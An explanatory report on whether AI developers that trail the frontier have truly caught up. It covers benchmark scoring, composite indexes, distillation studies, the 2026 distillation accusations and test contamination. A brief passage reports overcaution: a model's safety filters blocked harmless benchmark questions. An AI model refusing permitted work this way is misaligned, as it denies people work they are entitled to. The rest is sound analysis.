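# Benchmark parity and real-world parity in claims that AI followers have caught up

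## What it means to say that a follower has caught up

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually announce a new model with a table comparing its test scores with those of its rivals. When a company that has been behind reports scores about as high as the leaders', journalists, and often the company itself, conclude that it has caught up. These claims reach investors, governments and customers choosing a model.

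A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. A follower is a developer whose models reach a level of capability after another developer's models have reached it. No developer leads or follows permanently. On an index kept by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

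Many followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. The leading companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Comparisons of "open" and "closed" models therefore overlap considerably with comparisons of followers and leaders, but not completely, since a follower can also keep its weights private.

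### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. CritPt v2, for instance, consists of 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes rankings, uses 40 of them and dropped the 30 that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts. Each model gets five attempts at each problem, 200 in all, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers call this measure pass@1, because each attempt counts as if it were the only one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72%, or about 144 successes. With only 40 problems, reliably solving one more adds 2.5 points, so a lead of two or three points means little.

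A benchmark's marking rule can matter as much as its questions. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and a model earns credit for a task only if its answer meets all of that task's criteria. If one model met each criterion 92% of the time and another 96%, independently across criteria, they would score four points apart with partial credit. With all-or-nothing marking, they would pass about 34% and 59% of the tasks.

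A model's score may also depend on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and limits. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis gives every model a tool for running code, no internet connection and at most 500 steps per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, in one of the company's indexes and 56% in another, where the model ran inside OpenAI's own coding product, Codex. The difference is about two tasks in 66 and could be chance. The effort setting, which governs how much computation a model spends on a task, has a far larger effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on Artificial Analysis' main index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much.

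Testers also have to decide what to do when a model declines to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had safety filters that blocked some harmless test questions, and a tester could either count the refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that testers made different choices. Artificial Analysis recorded the older model answering instead on roughly 8% of tasks.

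Whoever runs the test makes all these choices, and a developer testing its own model also picks which results to publish. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted 24 that tested vision or work as an agent (acting through tools over many steps), and none that tested long documents or knowledge relevant to safety, such as biology and hacking. Independent testers, including Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, test every model under the same conditions. This makes comparisons fairer but doesn't always show the best score a model could reach, because getting a model's best performance takes time and money. A few governments also test models, including the United States through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

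### What a composite index averages

Overall rankings of models usually use a composite, a single number that combines the results of many tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is probably the composite that press reports quote most. Its fifth version, from October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests.

| Category (25% each) | Test | Weight | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects with thousands of source files |
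| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office routines across simulated business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Reasoning over long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real software that a maintainer would accept |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Command-line work |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research workflows on the command line |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics |
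| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not giving wrong answers in place of declining |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert-level reasoning and knowledge |

Most of these scores are percentages, but the AA-Briefcase score is an Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000.

An average score does not show how a model's performance varies across tasks. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) breaks down the overall score of 26 for Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, into roughly 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general questions. Models with the same overall score can also differ considerably. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53, but Astra scored seven points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and used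 about a third as many tokens (the word fragments that models produce) per task.

A model's total score also depends on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on September 1, 2026, and 53 eight days later. Between those dates, the company added two harder tests, dropped one on which the best models had no room left to improve, and doubled to 40% the weight of held-out benchmarks, whose questions or answers testers keep from developers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 raised that share to 60%, and the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests were both harder and more often private, so it is unclear from the jump how much each change contributed. The gap also varied by test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but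 trailed the best by 29 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 31 on HLE-Diamond.

The choice of weights is a matter of judgment, and scaling01 objects to it: an average with hand-picked weights takes no account of how hard each test is or how well it separates strong models from weak ones. On this view the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids hand-picked weights through item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In its standard form the expected score is

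score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and a the steepness with which scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all the values together so that they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. A model can then get a rating without having taken every test, and a few extra points on an easy test barely move it. Someone still has to choose which tests go in. Artificial Analysis now publishes an index of this type as well, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time.

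### Three claims in one phrase

"Caught up" can mean that a follower's model matches the leader's scores on published tests, that it would do equally well on comparable tasks that no developer had prepared for, or that people would find it equally useful in their work. Launch announcements mostly offer evidence of equal scores on headline benchmarks, the widely quoted public tests.

Suppose a leader's model and a follower's model each repair 90 of 100 software bugs in a public collection. A company then writes 100 new bugs of the same kind and difficulty and keeps them private until the test. The leader's model repairs 88 and the follower's 71. Finally, the company gives both models a month of its own bug reports. Its engineers accept the leader's repairs without rework 60% of the time and the follower's 35% of the time. The tie at 90 was real, but it would have been a poor basis for choosing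 a model. Even if the follower's model had also repaired 88 of the new bugs, it might have done worse on the real work, for example because it was slow or handled the company's tools clumsily.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, but that the firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around its model and largely to the imperfect match between benchmarks and work. A claim of equal usefulness needs this kind of evidence, though one firm's preference is thin evidence and partly concerns the product rather than the model.

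Leaders' scores mislead in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, but users did not have a better experience with it. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3 had superb benchmark results but was hardly used for work with agents. Lambert suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American leaders do, but he rejects the idea that this explains their standing and calls their models "genuinely strong", if less robust in use. Models with unequal scores can also be equally useful for a task that both can do easily, in which case a company may lose nothing by choosing the weaker, cheaper one.

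Evidence for the three claims arrives at different times, with scores published on launch day and experience at work building up over weeks or months. When Kimi K3 appeared on July 16, 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work. Moonshot planned to release the weights eleven days later.

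### Distance in time

Points on one test do not translate into points on another, so analysts often express the gap between a follower and the frontier in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on September 12, 2024. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched o1-preview on several tests. Looking back from that date, DeepSeek was 130 days behind, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the same figure. The forward-looking gap in September 2024, meaning the time DeepSeek would take to match o1-preview, was also 130 days, but nobody could have known it then.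 By January OpenAI had already released the full o1, a stronger model, and nobody yet knew how long DeepSeek would take to match it.

The measured delay depends on the tests, even with both release dates fixed. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for reasoning models, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. DeepSeek closed that difference only with a revised R1 in May 2025, which makes the delay 8.5 months. The backward-looking gap also grows by a day each day the follower releases nothing better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3.

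A forward-looking gap is a forecast and can be wrong like any other. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's count of 93 days, on the Progress Index, is for the same date.

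As of early December 2026, Anthropic leads. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 on the Progress Index, against 337 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which is about six months behind. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Other open-weight models score well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on that index. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, Hy4 from the Chinese company Tencent at 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI at 32. Both the order and the tests behind it can change quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis had ranked Meta third among developers and Google seventh, behind both Moonshot and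 Z.AI.

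## Models trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023, and what distillation copies

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, university groups began announcing chatbots that seemed nearly as good and had cost a few hundred dollars to train. Two of the best known, Alpaca and Vicuna, started from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had shared with researchers in February. LLaMA was a base model, which Meta had pre-trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, so it could continue a passage fluently but often failed to do what a user asked. To fix this, the university groups fine-tuned LLaMA, giving it a short further round of training on answers from OpenAI's models.

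In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more like them, and got 52,000 examples for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89. They were surprised by the result, and warned that the test was small. Alpaca also made things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which had moved its capital in 1974.

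The more famous claim, that a cheap model had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, comes from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which researchers from several universities published two weeks later. They had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. GPT-4 helped write the 80 test questions and also judged the answers. For each question, GPT-4 scored Vicuna's answer and another chatbot's side by side, each out of 10, and the researchers added up the scores.

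| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The last row gives 92%, which the headline rounded down to 90%, with an asterisk leading to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Even as a rough measure, it has problems. LLaMA without any fine-tuning got 74% of Vicuna's total, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on its opponent, although its answers presumably stayed the same. That variation is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. LMSYS added that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics answers, and Vicuna was weak in both areas.

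### Testing the imitations

Many people in the technology industry concluded from such results that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this at Berkeley in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Seven of the eight authors had built an imitation model earlier that year, so they were not hostile to the idea.

Their main training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They fine-tuned three base models on it, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 paid crowd workers compared the results with ChatGPT's answers to 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The researchers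 left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably. The workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

The group then tested the imitation models on benchmarks with fixed answers: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia). However much conversation data the researchers added, the imitation models did no better than their base models on any of these tests, and they did worse on some. This was clearest on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

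| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions resembling the test's | 22 | 27 |

Some of the drop in the middle row may come from how the answers were phrased. The researchers attributed the drop to a mismatch between chatty training data and the tests, and a test that requires an exact match can mark a correct answer wrong if it appears inside a longer sentence. The last row shows the effect of tuning directly to a test. ChatGPT wrote thousands of questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on them closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. So imitation could transfer a particular skill if the data concentrated on it.

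Larger base models, by contrast, did steadily better across the tests. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should improve their base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. They used size as a stand-in for base model quality, and noted that better pre-training data might also improve it.

The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time. The model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, nearly as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83%). Imitation training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, both ChatGPT and the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the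 imitation model's was entirely wrong.

These results date from 2023. The base models were small and weak, the training sets were perhaps a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, and the researchers tried only simple ways of collecting answers. They also warned that contamination might have raised ChatGPT's scores, in which case the real gap was smaller.

### How distillation works

Distillation now means training a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The term once had a narrower sense, as Nathan Lambert notes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026). In that sense, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough of these probabilities for that, so a follower has to train on the text alone.

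The follower first collects prompts, for example coding problems or questions from users. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, usually discarding bad ones. Then it fine-tunes the student to reproduce what is left, token by token, by reducing

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The loss would be zero if the student predicted every token with certainty.

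The formula counts all tokens equally, which helps to explain why style transfers so easily. In an answer of 300 tokens, the name or date that makes it true may take up three, and most of the rest is phrasing and structure. The student also learns more about what appears often in the answers. If a follower collected 100,000 answers, nearly all of them would show how the teacher opens and organises a reply, perhaps several hundred would deal with a common programming error, and one would mention the treaty that ended a minor seventeenth-century war. Anything the teacher knows that no prompt touched on would be missing from the data.

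Gudibande and colleagues, like several other researchers, thought that a base model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They also warned that training a student model to reproduce facts it does not know may teach it to make confident-sounding guesses.

### What the reasoning models changed

The case for distillation became much stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and a set of smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* and later accounts such as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describe fine-tuning existing models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had generated with R1 and selected. The examples included reasoning traces, the long reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the smaller models'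 scores with R1's.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. A student model cannot get an AIME problem right just by sounding like R1, so this one had learned more than style. It also did better than the same base model trained without a teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts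 more likely. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that this model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model.

The pessimism of 2023 was too general, though its details held up fairly well. The R1 students had much better base models than LLaMA, and DeepSeek's data concentrated on reasoning, so they were closer to the successful Natural Questions experiment than to the broad imitation of ChatGPT. The traces also contained far more information than a bare answer. Developers usually check traces against known solutions before using them, but *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) cites a finding that their structure may matter even more than their correctness, which suggests that a style of working through problems step by step can be part of the skill.

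How far the skill extends depends on the data and the test. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled models with models fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen traces. At 32 billion parameters, they tied at 60% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and came within five points of each other on MATH. On AIME, the model trained on 1,000 traces got 37% and DeepSeek's got 83%, a gap that the science questions didn't show.

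*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows something similar with traces from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 3% after training on questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces. On the harder MATH problems, it scored at most five points higher after training on traces than after training on answers alone.

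Evidence on unfamiliar subjects is thinner and less encouraging. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that small, curated sets of traces help with easy and medium problems in the subjects they cover but may not carry over to others, and that hard examples with varied reasoning strategies teach the most. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters before and after distillation, which earlier studies of the question had not done. In most set-ups, the student was worse after distillation. These students could already follow instructions and reason to some extent, and the teacher's traces seem to have disrupted abilities they already had.

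Long tasks are also difficult for a student model that copies a strong teacher, because it sees few of the mistakes it will make itself and gets little practice in recovering from them. If it goes wrong on one step in a hundred and never recovers, it will finish about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) gives this argument as a reason to doubt that distillation can reproduce the value of leading models. The argument is based on earlier research on imitation rather than on a new experiment with language models.

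Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model practises on its own attempts, including the failed ones. Its results also weaken the idea that a student can never pass its teacher. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists Skywork-OR1, which began as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and, after reinforcement learning, scored 79.7% on AIME, practically level with R1. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the teacher's ability as a ceiling on distillation, which is plausible for copying alone.

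### The accusations of 2026

By then distillation had become a political issue. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after R1 appeared, and in February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises the larger figures Anthropic published in September.

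| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reported in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported in February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days, March–April 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July 2026 |
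| Z.AI (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days, June–July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days, July 2026 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged more than 850,000 exchanges a day over its two weeks in July, over three times Moonshot's daily average. Anthropic's figure for Alibaba had also grown quickly. In June it was 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either most of the traffic came after that, or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

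Anthropic's February statement also listed the skills the companies were after. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use by agents. Moonshot sought those too, plus data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer through its screen. DeepSeek collected reasoning on various tasks, had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and asked for replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These efforts resemble the narrow imitation that worked in 2023 far more than the broad imitation that failed.

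OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Kimi K3 had learned from OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. By the end of September, the company was alleging wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

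China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June 2026. The ministry is right that American companies use distillation too. The American developer Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its own model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Anthropic doesn't dispute that distillation is a legitimate method, but it objects to companies covertly distilling Claude against its terms.

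### How much it contributes

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved. In February Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on. He thought that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he considered DeepSeek's share negligible and did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' results. The September figures are much larger. Under the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

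Lambert nevertheless became more sceptical over the year. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that developers use other models' outputs mainly to get a student model started in a new field, with about a million examples, and then put it through a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. As that process has grown, distillation has contributed less to the final result. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI company that distills from other models, argues much the same in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, and points out that DeepSeek had trained one version of R1, called R1-Zero, with no worked examples. R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME, nine points below R1. Its base model might have picked up other models' reasoning from the web, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same method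 succeeding with a Qwen model that predated the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation probably lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less, which was about the leading American companies' advantage. The savings range from several-fold on GPQA Diamond to more than a hundredfold on MATH. Distilled models may also look better on popular benchmarks than they are in general. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

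A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics. But weak results in some areas are poor evidence of distillation on their own, since models from a company with less computing power or different priorities would have them too.

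ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that, for other Chinese companies, losing access to rivals' models would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent ones. That prediction may soon be tested, because Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only weeks later and could have trained it on data it already had, so models released in 2027 will be better evidence.

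## Rewritten mathematics and coding tests that exposed contamination

A follower can also get a misleading score without copying anyone's model. Most headline benchmarks are public, and developers train their models on web text, where the questions and answers are easy to find. If a model has seen a question and its answer in training, which researchers call contamination, a correct response is weak evidence of how it would do on a similar question it hasn't seen. Researchers measure contamination mainly by writing or collecting new problems like the old ones and checking which models do worse on them.

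### How test questions get into training data

In the simplest case, people post benchmark questions in code repositories, forums and papers, often with worked solutions, and a developer copies them into its training data when it collects text from the whole web. Developers usually try to remove them, for example by deleting any document that shares a long run of words with a test question, but this filter misses paraphrases and translations. Synthetic data is even harder to filter. Developers now use models to write practice problems in bulk, and if they supply test questions as examples, they may get the same questions back with different names and numbers. Testing can also leak questions, because a tester has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs nowhere else.

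How much contamination raises a score depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a test's questions and gets 60% of the others right. Its score is 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, eight points more than it would get on new questions. In general,

score = m + (1 − m)a

where m is the share of questions memorised and a is the model's accuracy on questions it hasn't seen. The inflation is m(1 − a). A model with a true accuracy of 95% would gain only one point from memorising the same 20%, because it would have got nearly all of those questions right anyway. The formula assumes that the model always answers memorised questions correctly and that they are as hard as the rest.

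Tuning to a test means training on tasks that resemble the test's, without necessarily using its questions. Gudibande and colleagues did this deliberately with Natural Questions. A tuned model gets better at that kind of question, including new ones, but the improvement may not extend to other tasks. New questions of the same kind will therefore expose contamination but mostly won't reveal tuning, which shows up only on a different kind of test. Contamination and tuning overlap in practice, since a synthetic problem can be close enough to a test question to be a paraphrase of it.

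### GSM1k

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was a standard test of reasoning by 2024, and the best models scored over 95%. To find out how much of that score came from memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a new test, GSM1k, as similar to GSM8K as they could make it. Annotators at the data company Scale AI looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the reviews. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes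 with large numbers. The work cost about $180,000, and Scale kept the final 1,205 problems private.

The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. The researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the odd one out. People picked correctly 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may have been slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K, also scored about the same on both tests, though GPT-2's result is weak evidence because it solved less than 1% of either.

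| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
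| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Differences of up to about two points could be chance. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost accuracy at almost every size, while the scores of the frontier models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, barely changed. This could matter a good deal for a claim of parity, because the smaller Llama 3 model had nearly caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K but was six points behind it on GSM1k.

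A model could lose points on the new problems and still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model, lost six points but still solved half of them, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

The frontier models may have held up because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough not to need the memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. The formula above also supports this explanation. Mistral Medium would lose 3.5 points if it had memorised about 14% of GSM8K. The same share would have inflated Mistral Large's score by only two points, which GSM1k could barely have detected, so a small drop is compatible with a fair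 amount of contamination.

The researchers also looked for memorisation directly. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they calculated the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions and compared it with the model's drop in score. The rank correlation was 0.36, which is positive but fairly weak. (Their abstract gives 0.36 as r², but a correlation of 0.36 would make r² about 0.13.) Some models didn't fit this pattern. Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points although it assigned the test questions a relatively low probability. Its makers had trained it with a reward model built on synthetic data, which might have passed on correct reasoning chains but not the questions themselves. The Llemma models lost almost nothing, although their makers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

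Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was only part of the explanation. They suggested that some developers had collected training data similar to the benchmark, or had saved several versions of a model during training and picked the one with the best benchmark score. GSM1k probably understates the effect of collecting similar data, because training on GSM8K-style problems should help almost as much on GSM1k, whose problems people could hardly tell apart from GSM8K's.

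### Qwen2.5 and the unfinished problems

In 2025 several research groups reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when training rewarded their answers at random, while Meta's Llama models did not. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the improvement came from memorization. It had appeared on old public tests such as MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the random rewards might have been prompting the model to recall answers it already had.

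The models received the first 60% of each problem's text and had to continue it. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely reproduce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

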